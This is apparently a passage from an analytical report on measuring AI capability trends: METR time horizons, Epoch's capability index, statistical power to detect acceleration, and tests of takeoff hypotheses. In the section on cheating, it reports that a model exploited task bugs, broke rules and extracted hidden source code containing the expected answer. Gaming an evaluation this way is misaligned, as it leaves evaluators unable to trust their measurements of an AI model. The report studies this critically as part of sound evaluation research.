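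The whole overestimate carries over to a later model that scores 50% on the test. The first strong results on a new benchmark therefore tend to exaggerate acceleration. The estimate should improve once several capable models have been tested, so an alarm that depends on a newly added benchmark is worth recalculating then.

Some analysts drop very low and very high scores, as Ho and colleagues do in their simulations. Each dropped score contains little information, but frontier models lose more scores than other models do. Suppose 41 benchmarks with slopes of 0.1 have difficulties spread evenly from 85 to 165. If the analyst keeps only scores between 5% and 95%, a model with a capability of 125 keeps 29 scores, and a frontier model at 160 keeps 18.

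The cut-off also creates a bias. If a model's true score is 95% and random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the analyst keeps only results of 95% or lower. Those results average 93.4%, which makes the model look about 0.3 units weaker at a slope of 1, or six months behind, and so hides acceleration. At the bottom of the score range, the same rule keeps only the scores on new tests that random error raised. This makes the tests look easier, which partly cancels the overestimate of their difficulty.

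### How long a benchmark stays useful

Ho and colleagues estimate that most recent benchmarks saturate in one to two years, and some in only months. In the ECI's equation, the frontier takes 5.9/(α·r) years to go from a score of 5% to 95%, where α is the slope of the benchmark's score curve and r is the yearly gain in capability. At 14 points a year, this takes two years on ARC-AGI and more than five on WeirdML. If the pace doubled, both times would halve, and each benchmark would cover half as many releases unless companies released models more often.

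Ho and colleagues warn against treating shorter benchmark lifetimes as evidence of acceleration, because people watching ordinary benchmarks don't know how steep each test is or how difficult it is compared with the last one. The ECI's newer benchmarks are about 1.5 times as steep as its older ones. At an unchanged pace of progress, this would shorten their useful lives by a third, which could be mistaken for acceleration.

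Replacing a benchmark also becomes more expensive as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks that would each take a person 32 hours. Having two people complete each task would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If the longest tasks in the existing suite take 16 hours, the new tasks would extend its range by one doubling, which is about four months of progress at the recent pace. The next doubling would require twice as many hours of work.

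### METR's task suite fills up

METR's time-horizon suite is a well-documented example of a benchmark running short of suitable tasks as models improved. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that frontier models' time horizons moved through during 2025. If a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of 14 independent tasks, its measured success rate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

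METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released on 29 January, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours, to 31. The upper confidence limit on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated.

On 8 May, METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This was the top of the range that the suite could measure, and METR warned that measurements above it were unreliable. The table shows METR's estimates on the enlarged suite, with the width of each interval in doublings. The first four estimates date from January, before METR corrected a modelling mistake in March. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

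| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.1 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 2.7 |

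At one doubling every four months, the Mythos interval spans almost 11 months of progress. Its upper end is also an extrapolation, because the suite has no task longer than 30 hours. The suite could show that Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5, but not whether the pace had changed between Opus 4.5 and Mythos.

### Which way the suite's errors point

Saturation also makes the results depend more on the analyst's choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) used several methods to recalculate the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the top model in March.

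| Analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, better performance produces a lower horizon. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures on them make the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to constrain the fit.

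METR doesn't know exactly how long people need for each task, so the tasks that appear longest probably include many whose lengths it has overestimated. This inflates the horizons of the models that reach them. METR finds it plausible that correcting the overestimates would reduce frontier models' horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Horizons also drop when only private tasks are counted, almost entirely because this leaves out RE-Bench, a group of five public tasks in machine-learning research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

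Most of METR's alternatives to the standard method lower the 50% horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, so the standard method has probably overstated recent acceleration. Suppose the horizon was doubling 1.5 times a year and then appeared to double three times in the next year, twice the earlier rate. Lowering the final horizon estimate by 35%, the largest reduction METR found from changing the curve, would make the new rate only 1.6 times the earlier one. Other curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%, so the standard 80% estimates may understate acceleration.

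Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an error that would also hide acceleration. He estimated how hard each task was for 26 AI systems instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, then rose almost in a straight line. The frontier crossed that 2-to-30-minute range roughly between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Fithian is right, the time horizon exaggerates progress before late 2024 and understates the acceleration that followed.

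### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the acceleration ratio. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in human completion times to METR's analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

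This is good evidence that the estimated average pace is sound, but weaker evidence about a bend at the end of the record, because errors in the last few models' horizons can change the latest slope a lot and the overall trend only a little. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those people would have finished sooner, making the long tasks look too short and the newest models' horizons too low.

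Such errors did not cancel when METR changed its task suite in January. Among the 14 models it remeasured, time-horizon estimates tended to fall for older models and rise for newer ones. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 35%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. For mostly the same models, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, so measured growth was 1.26 times as fast. METR attributes the change to a slightly different mix of task difficulty.

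The acceleration ratio barely changes if every model moves to the new suite. On the old suite, growth since 2024 was 1.52 times as fast as growth since 2023, and on the new one it was 1.48 times as fast. But METR did not retest models from before 2023, and its long-run doubling time stayed at about 196 days. On the old suite, growth since 2023 was 1.18 times as fast as that long-run trend, and on the new one it was 1.50 times as fast. The periods overlap, so these figures are not proper before-and-after ratios, but they show how much apparent acceleration can come from retesting only the recent models.

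Even on a single suite, the data don't determine the shape of the trend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four growth curves that fit the 1.1 results about equally well but give very different predictions.

### Cheating, missing models and the November update

Newer models can also make their own results hard to score. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs or broke task rules more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

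METR usually counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several informative long tasks. The first two estimates differ by about four and a half doublings, or 18 months of progress. METR does not consider any of the three reliable. Counting cheating as failure would hide acceleration if newer models cheat on tasks they could have done honestly, and counting it as success would exaggerate acceleration.

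Other models are missing altogether. At the start of September, METR's 1.1 series had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR has limited capacity and publishes only estimates it considers reliable. If the strongest models are the hardest to measure, their absence hides acceleration, but METR's list doesn't show whether this has happened.

The update by Kinniment and colleagues on 20 November again extended the suite to longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that the update also includes more open-ended tasks, and that the times people would need for the longer tasks are estimates. The previous suite had a similar weakness, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. When METR compared earlier estimates with measured times, it calculated that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length.

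Independent errors of that size would partly average out over many tasks, but a bias shared by the people making the estimates would not. If they overestimated the length of the new tasks by 50%, models whose scores depend on those tasks would gain more than two months of apparent progress. Models measured only on the shorter tasks would be unaffected, so the trend would bend upward where the new tasks take over.

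## How large an acceleration the frontier releases can reveal

Even with perfect tests, the small number of frontier releases would limit what the record can reveal. A change of pace is the difference between two slopes, and each slope is estimated from six or seven models. The power figures and refitted slopes below are this report's own calculations from Epoch AI's published scores. They take the ECI's intervals at face value, though Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has trustworthy intervals.

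If the break date is fixed in advance, the 13 record-setting reasoning models released up to June 2026 are enough to reliably detect an acceleration of about 1.6x, but usually not one of 1.3x. The estimate from these models is about 1.3x, and it rises to 1.7x if one small model from 2024 is left out.

### The error in a change of slope

Take n releases spaced evenly over T years, with a known break date in the middle. The scores scatter around their trend with a standard deviation of s points. Then:

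standard error of the change in slope ≈ 13.9·s / (T·√n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. The 13.9 comes from the standard errors of the two slopes. When a single line is fitted to m releases spread evenly over D years, the dates have a standard deviation of D/√12, so the slope has a standard error of √12·s/(D·√m). Each half of the record has n/2 releases over T/2 years, so each slope has a standard error of 9.8·s/(T·√n). The difference between two independent slopes has a standard error √2 times as large, and 9.8 × √2 ≈ 13.9.

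The formula is the same whether the two lines must meet at the break or capability can jump there. Allowing for a jump can change the estimate, but doesn't make it less precise when the break is in the middle.

If companies set records at a steady rate of k a year, then n = kT and the error is proportional to T^−1.5. Doubling T, the length of the benchmark record, therefore cuts the error by a factor of about 2.8. A factor of 2 comes from the longer span, over which the same errors in individual scores tilt the line half as much, and a factor of √2 comes from having twice as many releases.

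### What thirteen releases can detect

Epoch AI's 13 models span 1.74 years, from o1-mini on 12 September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Their scatter around a line with one bend is about 1.1 points. The formula gives a standard error of 2.4 points a year.

At a 5% false positive rate, a change counts as detected when its estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to reach that threshold, the true change has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 6.8 points a year. If the average pace is 14 points a year, this is a rise from 10.6 to 17.4 points a year, so the minimum detectable acceleration is about 1.6x. Accounting for the uncertainty in s, which is estimated from only 13 models, raises the minimum to about 1.7x.

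The table gives the power of this record for other ratios, and how long a record would need to be to reach 80% power at the same rate of releases. Half of that length has to fall after the break.

| True ratio | Pace before and after (points a year) | Power with 13 releases | Record needed for 80% power | Releases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 13.3 and 14.7 | 9% | 5.2 years | 39 |
| 1.2x | 12.7 and 15.3 | 18% | 3.4 years | 25 |
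| 1.3x | 12.2 and 15.8 | 32% | 2.6 years | 20 |
| 1.5x | 11.2 and 16.8 | 63% | 2.0 years | 15 |
| 2x | 9.3 and 18.7 | 97% | 1.4 years | 11 |

The frontier releases would reveal an acceleration as large as the one in 2024, which Epoch AI put at 90%, about 95% of the time. A 1.1x acceleration would produce a significant result only slightly more often than no acceleration.

### How one model changes the answer

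A break at 1 September 2025 leaves six models before it and seven after. The best-fitting bent line rises by 12.5 points a year before the break and 16.2 after it, a ratio of 1.3x. If the pace had not changed, noise alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time (a p-value of 0.15). The 90% interval for the ratio runs from 0.96x to 1.75x, which includes an unchanged pace but excludes a doubling.

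Without o1-mini, the slopes are 9.8 and 17.1, the ratio is 1.7x and the p-value is 0.01. The interval becomes 1.25x to 2.6x, which now excludes an unchanged pace and no longer excludes a doubling. Leaving out any one of the other twelve models instead has a much smaller effect, giving a ratio between 1.16x and 1.36x.

The reason is that o1-mini is at the far end of the record, where a point has the most leverage on a fitted line. Based on the other models before the break, its expected score at release was about 140, but it scored 136.6. Epoch's 90% interval for that score runs from 133.0 to 138.0. With the other scores fixed, moving o1-mini from the bottom of that interval to the top raises the ratio from 0.99x to 1.44x.

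There is a case for leaving out the September 2024 model, because it was small and the jump to o1 three months later may reflect a new method maturing more than the ordinary pace of progress. But it held the record under Epoch's rule, and an analyst who drops it after seeing how that changes the answer can no longer claim a 5% false-positive rate. I would not put much weight on the result with or without it, because whether Epoch's index accelerated in late 2025 should not depend on how good a small model was in September 2024.

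### The records set since June 2026

At least three later models have set records. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) dates Fable 5.1 to about 1 September, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* dates Astra to 3 September. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the trend for reasoning models before Astra.

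That last score is a real surprise. Anthropic released the model on 9 November, and it scored about 6 points above Epoch's line for that date, right at the top of the 90% prediction interval. Adding the three models to the fit, with the break still at 1 September 2025, gives these results:

| Models in the fit | Pace before | Pace after | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 13 | 12.5 | 16.2 | 1.3x | 0.15 |
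| Original 13 without o1-mini | 9.8 | 17.1 | 1.7x | 0.01 |
| All 16 | 12.0 | 17.1 | 1.4x | 0.08 |
| All 16 without o1-mini | 9.3 | 17.6 | 1.9x | 0.03 |

The minimum detectable acceleration stays near 1.7x even with five more months of data, because Fable 5.2 is so far from the other models that it raises the scatter from 1.1 points to 1.7. The extra data should have lowered the minimum to about 1.4x.

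The newer scores also come from later editions of the index. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a model's score can change even if its own results don't. Recent revisions have mostly raised scores. In June, ProPakistani reported 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and by 1 September Epoch listed them at 162.5 and 161.7. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1 rose from 164 in September to 166 in October, when it tied with Gemini 4 Argon.

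Epoch fixes GPT-5's score at 150, so raising newer models' scores steepens the line only after August 2025. If the best models score three points higher in the November edition than in the 1 September edition, and one point higher in Lee's, converting all the scores to the older scale lowers the 16-model ratio from 1.4x to 1.2x. Converting to the newer scale would probably raise it above 1.4x. An analyst needs all the scores from a single edition, and even then the ratio may change with the next edition.

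### When nobody knows the break date

AI assistance has no known start date, and searching for the best break date makes false alarms more likely. Moving the break in the 13-model fit from 1 September to 7 October 2025 raises the ratio from 1.29x to 1.36x and lowers the p-value from 0.15 to 0.07.

In 1993, the economist Donald Andrews worked out how much stricter a test has to be when the analyst searches for the date of a change. The analyst divides the change in slope by its standard error, squares the result, repeats this for every candidate date and keeps the largest value. The 5% threshold is 3.84 for a single date chosen in advance. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews 2003) gives 8.68 for a search that leaves out the first and last 15% of the record. The estimated change in slope therefore has to be 2.95 standard errors from zero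 instead of 1.96, which raises the minimum detectable acceleration from 1.6x to about 2x.

Narrowing the search for a break makes smaller accelerations detectable. If the analyst has good reason to look only in the middle tenth of the record, about two months here, the threshold is 5.65 and the smallest detectable acceleration is about 1.8x. Leaving out 15% of the 13-model record at each end removes about three months from each, so the test cannot place a break after early March 2026.

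The 13 models give values of 2.4 for a break on 1 September and 4.0 for one on 7 October, both far below the 8.68 needed at the 5% level. Without o1-mini, the September value is 10.1, which passes at the 5% level but is below the 12.16 needed at the 1% level.

These thresholds are only a rough guide for such a short record, because Andrews derived them for large samples. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that they perform poorly when an explanatory variable is highly persistent or when the noise is uneven. Both conditions are a concern here, because calendar time only rises and Epoch's 90% intervals widen from 2.8 points for o1 to 6.4 points for Claude Fable 5. O'Reilly and Whelan recommend a wild bootstrap, which randomly alters the real residuals (the gaps between scores and the fitted line) to produce many artificial records with no break. The analyst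 runs the full search on each one and sets the threshold from the results. This takes seconds with 13 models and would be a better basis for an alarm than any printed table.

### Errors that neighbouring releases share

The formula assumes that each release provides independent evidence. But successive models often share a developer, a training method and a set of benchmarks, so whatever makes one score too high may also make the next too high.

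If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, the true standard error for 13 releases is about 1.7 times the one an analyst would calculate by assuming independent errors. This is partly because correlated errors cancel less, and partly because the fitted line follows them, so the residuals understate the noise. The minimum detectable acceleration rises to about 2.4x, even when the break date is known.

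The residuals show no such pattern. The correlation between neighbouring residuals is about −0.3, though 13 models are too few to measure it well. The amount of scatter is more worrying. Epoch's intervals imply a typical error of about 1.4 points per score, but the scores scatter around the bent line by only 1.1. Independent errors of 1.4 points should produce at least that much scatter, even without real differences between models. One explanation is that much of the error moves many scores together, as the revisions to the index did. Such an error can bend the whole trend without adding any scatter.

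### Which releases count

Using only record-setting releases discards most of the data, and the discarded releases are not a random sample. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 on 9 July 2026 and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 on 24 July. Both were within 1.5 points of the record but more than 2 points below the trend line by then. The fit excludes them because neither set a record.

A slow period at the end of the record therefore does not show up until a new frontier release ends it. Adding these two models to the original 13 lowers the ratio from 1.3x to 1.03x. A fair refit would also add the near misses from earlier years, but this one shows how much the selection rule can matter.

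Taking the highest score as the record also favours lucky scores. With two equally good models, the higher score is on average 0.56 standard deviations above their true level, and with five it is 1.16. If the error in each score has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, going from two equally good models to five would raise the record by about 0.8 points. That equals three weeks of progress, so an increase in the number of closely matched models at the frontier could produce a slight false acceleration but not a large one.

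In its April comparison of curves, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, including record-setters only, the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a daily series that carries the best available score forward. The daily series does register a slow period as it happens, but its points are not separate evidence. The 13-model record contains 635 days, and using 635 instead of 13 in the formula would make the standard error seven times too small. Epoch allowed for this by removing whole blocks of days when it checked how stable its results were.

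### Large releases, small releases and their dates

Two hypothetical developers both improve at 14 points a year. One releases a single model after six months, 7 points better than its last. The other releases a model every two months, each about 2.3 points better than the one before. The first developer appears to have stalled after five months, then to have jumped a month later.

The single release and the three releases lie on the same line. If the starting level is known, a scatter of 1.1 points gives fairly similar errors in the measured pace, 2.2 points a year for the single release and 1.8 for the three. But the single release fits a steady climb and a one-time jump of 7 points equally well. With three releases, a jump would show as one large gap between two small ones.

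Release dates can affect the ratio as much as scores do. Epoch dates GPT-5 Pro to 7 October 2025, two months after GPT-5, and scores it only 0.3 points higher. If OpenAI had released the same model on the same day as GPT-5, the 13-model ratio would be 1.13x instead of 1.29x, even though nobody's capability or research would have been different.

Records have also become more frequent, with an average gap of 66 days up to GPT-5 and 41 days from GPT-5 Pro onwards. On a chart that carries the best score forward, shorter gaps keep the public frontier closer to developers' actual capabilities. This effect is only about half a point, so it cannot explain much of the measured change.

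### Unreleased models and release delays

METR's assessment of Anthropic could use models that were never released to the public. According to the formula, doubling the number of models from 13 to 26 over the same period would lower the minimum detectable acceleration from 1.6x to 1.4x, but only if the models' errors are independent.

Internal models also have better dates. Feedback depends on when researchers could first use a model, and the release date is later by a delay that outsiders usually do not know. A constant delay shifts the whole record later without changing its slope. It hides only the most recent months, but those are the months in which a new acceleration would appear.

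A changing delay alters the measured pace:

public pace = internal pace / (1 + d)

Here d is the change in the delay, in years, for each year of internal progress. If a developer shortens its delay by three months over a year, d is −0.25, and the public sees twelve months of progress in nine, an apparent acceleration of 1.33x even though the pace inside the company hasn't changed. If the delay grows by three months instead, perhaps because of longer safety testing, an internal acceleration of 1.25x doesn't show in the public releases at all.

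Competition could shorten delays and safety concerns could lengthen them, so the direction of this error is unknown. Developers could remove most of the error by publishing the date when most of their researchers gained access to each model. These dates would reveal much less than the material Anthropic redacted.

### What would add power

Time helps detection more than anything else, because it lengthens the record after a break and, when the break comes later, makes the old trend better known. If the old trend were known exactly and capability could not jump, a test would have 80% power to detect a 2x acceleration from 14 points a year after about three months, a 1.3x acceleration after seven and a 1.1x acceleration after fifteen. Allowing for a jump makes each wait about 1.6 times as long. The three-month figure is close to the detection time that Ho and colleagues found in their simulations,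 but their old trend was long and densely sampled, while the real trend for reasoning models began only in September 2024.

Denser data would help less, because quadrupling the number of independent models only halves the error. If measurement error makes up half the variance in s, removing it would shorten the record needed for any given ratio by about a fifth.

Retesting fixed models is the easiest way to find some of that error. A fixed model does not improve, so if its score rises after a change of tasks, software or index edition, the whole rise comes from the change in the scale. Retesting a dozen models from different years after every change would show whether the gaps between scores at the top of the scale had widened. Kinniment and colleagues' new task suite for public models is an obvious place to do this.

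Another option is a contest without a score ceiling. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants race to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. In principle, their times can always halve again. Each record also comes with the code that produced it. METR (2026) analysed the contest's history in April. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement.

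The contest also measures something closer to research itself. The question that matters for feedback is whether better methods have arrived faster, and *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that almost all the gains came from needing less computation. If the contest's records scattered around their trend by about four weeks' progress, as the ECI's do, 77 records over 22 months could reveal an acceleration of about 1.2x.

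In practice the trend is not straight. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, whereas two analyses cited by METR estimate that computational efficiency has improved 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year since the original GPT-2 in 2019. Early contestants were mostly catching up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records introduced a new idea, compared with 33% of the later ones, and the gains shrank once the published ideas that were easy to adopt had been used. Any test for acceleration has to compare the recent pace with a curve that was already slowing, and the result will depend on which curve is chosen.

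Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person, all from late 2025 or early 2026. One of the agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contestant had noticed. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep, and all four adapted or imported existing ideas. This is weak evidence about the limits of AI agents, because if a third of recent human records are inventions, four picked at random would include no invention about 20% of the time.

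The official history also omits failed attempts, the computing power each agent used and how closely people directed it. In a July note, METR (2026) adds that AI contributions to such contests are hard to measure against human effort, and that the results are hard to generalise because reports favour successes. A method that speeds up training of a model with 124 million parameters may not help with one a thousand times larger, although the Muon optimizer, invented for the speedrun, was used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

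METR suggests starting agents from a chosen point in the contest's history and comparing their progress with what people achieved from the same point. This controlled comparison avoids several of the problems above. Repeating it with each new generation of models, on a fixed computing budget, would directly measure how much research AI can do. It would also give evaluators as many observations as they could afford, instead of the seven or so a year that companies release.

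## Which takeoff hypotheses the data can and cannot reject

Benchmark scores can count against a takeoff hypothesis only if the hypothesis predicts a change of pace that the record is long enough to show. The table lists the acceleration ratios that six hypotheses predict and compares them with the evidence from late 2026. "Rejected" means the prediction falls outside a 90% interval.

| Hypothesis | Predicted ratio | Verdict | Assumption behind the verdict |
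|---|---|---|---|
| Constant progress since 2023 | 1x across 2024 | Rejected | New benchmarks did not create the 2024 bend |
| One change in 2024, constant since | 1x across autumn 2025 | Not rejected for the industry | o1-mini's score belongs in the record |
| Weak feedback by 2026 | 1.1x to 1.3x | Not rejected, but not supported either | Scores are no more accurate than they appear |
| Strong feedback by 2026 | About 2x | Only a sudden, industry-wide doubling is in doubt | Feedback could build up gradually or at one company |
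| Growth that becomes infinite at a finite date | 1.8x for mid-2028, 1.2x for mid-2035 | Rejected for dates before about October 2028 | The index itself becomes infinite |
| A plateau under way since mid-2025 | 0.5x or less | Rejected | The newest scores reflect real capability |

The record clearly excludes steady progress since 2023 and a plateau since 2025. It excludes only extreme versions of the other four hypotheses, and most of the disagreement among researchers is about those four.

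### Steady progress and a plateau

Epoch AI's bent-line fit puts the 2024 acceleration at 1.85x, with a lower bound of 1.3x, so a constant pace since 2023 does not fit. Its comparison of eight curves also supported acceleration on three of four measures. The harder mathematics and coding benchmarks that appeared in 2024 might have bent the index without any change in the models. But DeepSeek's V3 and R1 came out 25 days apart, too close together for new benchmarks to explain the 6.6-point gap between them. An index with less mathematics and code might show a smaller gap, so the comparison is weaker evidence for the size of the change than for its existence.

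The plateau hypothesis comes from *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which fits an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons in hours rather than to their logarithms. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth in hours is fastest, is 6 June 2025. The paper concludes only that a plateau may come soon.

If this curve is right, the horizon at the inflection point is half its final value, and its proportional growth is half as fast as it was at the start. Both predictions can be checked against later models. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection and had a horizon of 3.6 hours on METR's enlarged task suite. Even if 3.6 hours were the halfway mark, the horizon could never exceed about 7 hours. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval that starts at 8.5. The ECI also shows no sign that growth halved,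 since the interval for the ratio of growth after September 2025 to growth before it starts at 0.96x. The first half of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so the last few models largely determine where such a fit places the inflection.

The record cannot rule out a slowdown that began in the past few weeks. *METR Time Horizons* expects one in 2026 or 2027. It finds that horizons were growing about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024, and argues that growth will slow once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of computing budgets. A return to 3-fold growth would multiply the logarithmic growth rate by about 0.5, which is as easy to detect as a doubling. Fithian notes that METR's original chart ended with Mythos in May 2026, so the later evidence comes mainly from the ECI. Claude Fable 5.2's score in November was well above the trend.

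### No feedback, weak feedback and strong feedback

If the pace changed once in 2024 and has been constant since, the ratio of the pace after September 2025 to the pace before it should be 1x. The estimate from the 13 record-setting reasoning models is 1.3x, with an interval from 0.96x to 1.75x, so the data do not reject this hypothesis. They would reject it if o1-mini were left out, because the interval would then start at 1.25x.

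The weak-feedback hypothesis comes from reasoning about how AI companies do research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast but speeds up overall progress by only 1.15x to 1.2x, because engineering is only part of research labour and labour is only one of several inputs to progress. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

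Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets out a simple formula for such estimates:

overall pace = (2/3) × labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45 + 1/3

Labour and experiment compute are expressed as multiples of what the company would have had without AI. The exponents describe how strongly the discovery of methods responds to each input. Better methods supply two thirds of normal progress, and growth in training compute supplies the other third. In April 2026, Redwood Research's best guess was that AI had the same effect as making Anthropic's employees work 1.55 times as fast. Methods would then be discovered about 1.27 times as fast (1.55^0.55), and overall progress would be 1.18 times as fast.

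A test on the ECI record would detect a 1.2x acceleration only 18% of the time, so the record is almost useless for telling weak feedback from none.

Strong feedback would be easier to detect if it had reached the whole industry at once. An industry-wide doubling on 1 September 2025 would give a ratio of 2x, which is above the interval's upper end of 1.75x, so the data reject it, but only marginally. Adding the three later record-setters, whose scores come from different editions of the index, raises the upper end to roughly 2x.

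A gradual rise is harder to exclude. If the pace climbed evenly from 1x in September 2025 to 2x in June 2026, the average over those months would be about 1.5x, which is well inside the interval.

The pace could also have doubled at Anthropic alone. METR's main interval for the company, 1.5x to 2.8x, excludes both no feedback and weak feedback, although METR's other analyses go as low as 1.1x. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 models in the industry record, so a doubling at Anthropic may not have moved the frontier much.

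### Growth that becomes infinite at a finite date

Some takeoff hypotheses predict hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a quantity would become infinite at a finite date, but that frictions usually slow growth well before then and produce an S-curve. The infinite value is therefore not a serious forecast, but a hyperbola could still describe the years before frictions slow growth.

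The hyperbola in Epoch AI's comparison is:

y = a + b/(t₀ − t)

Capability y becomes infinite at date t₀. Its slope is b/(t₀ − t)², which grows at a proportional rate of 2/(t₀ − t) a year. That rate is 20% a year when t₀ is ten years away and 50% a year when it is four years away.

To see what a short record would show, split it in half. If the record lasts T years and t₀ is m years after its middle, then:

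- average slope in the first half = b / (m(m + T/2))
- average slope in the second half = b / (m(m − T/2))
- acceleration ratio = (m + T/2) / (m − T/2)
- change in slope = average pace × T/m

Epoch's 13 models span 1.74 years and their scores rise by about 14 points a year, so the change in slope is about 24.4/m points a year, where m is the number of years between the middle of the window and the date. Detecting the change with 80% power requires it to be at least 6.8 points a year, so m can be at most 3.6 years. Allowing for uncertainty in the scatter raises the required change to about 7.6 points a year and lowers the limit on m to 3.2 years. The test would therefore reliably detect the curve only if the date lay within roughly three to three and a half years of late July 2025, the middle of the window.

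| Date at which the curve becomes infinite | Yearly rise in slope at mid-record | Ratio between halves | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 100% | 2.5x | over 99% |
| Mid-2028 | 67% | 1.8x | 92% |
| Early 2029 | 56% | 1.6x | 80% |
| Mid-2030 | 40% | 1.4x | 52% |
| Mid-2035 | 20% | 1.2x | 17% |

The same formula converts the measured ratio into a date. The central estimate of 1.3x corresponds to about 2032, and the upper end of the interval, 1.75x, to about October 2028. The lower end is below 1x, so the data are also compatible with no such date. Excluding o1-mini, the interval would run from spring 2027 to mid-2032.

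A longer record would make much more distant takeoff dates detectable, because the slope changes more over a longer window and that change can be measured with less error. The greatest detectable distance from the middle of the record to the takeoff date grows as T^2.5, where T is the record's length. A record twice as long could reveal a takeoff date about 20 years from its middle. But over such a long period, gradual distortions of the scale could produce the same gentle curve.

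The calculation also assumes that the ECI itself becomes infinite. Theories of takeoff usually predict this of another quantity, such as the efficiency of AI methods, and the ECI behaves roughly like the logarithm of efficiency. If efficiency grows in proportion to a power of 1/(t₀ − t), where t₀ is the date it becomes infinite, the slope of the ECI rises by only a fraction 1/(t₀ − t) a year, or 25% a year when t₀ is four years away. A test on the 13 models would then reliably detect the curve only if t₀ fell before about June 2027, one year after the last release in the record. The rejection of dates before October 2028 is therefore much weaker than it looks, because efficiency could be on course to become infinite in 2028 without bending the ECI enough to detect.

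### Why fading feedback looks like self-sustaining feedback

A feedback loop can speed up progress but be unable to sustain the acceleration by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses elasticities to distinguish loops that can sustain acceleration from those that can't. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If 1% more research effort produces 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5.

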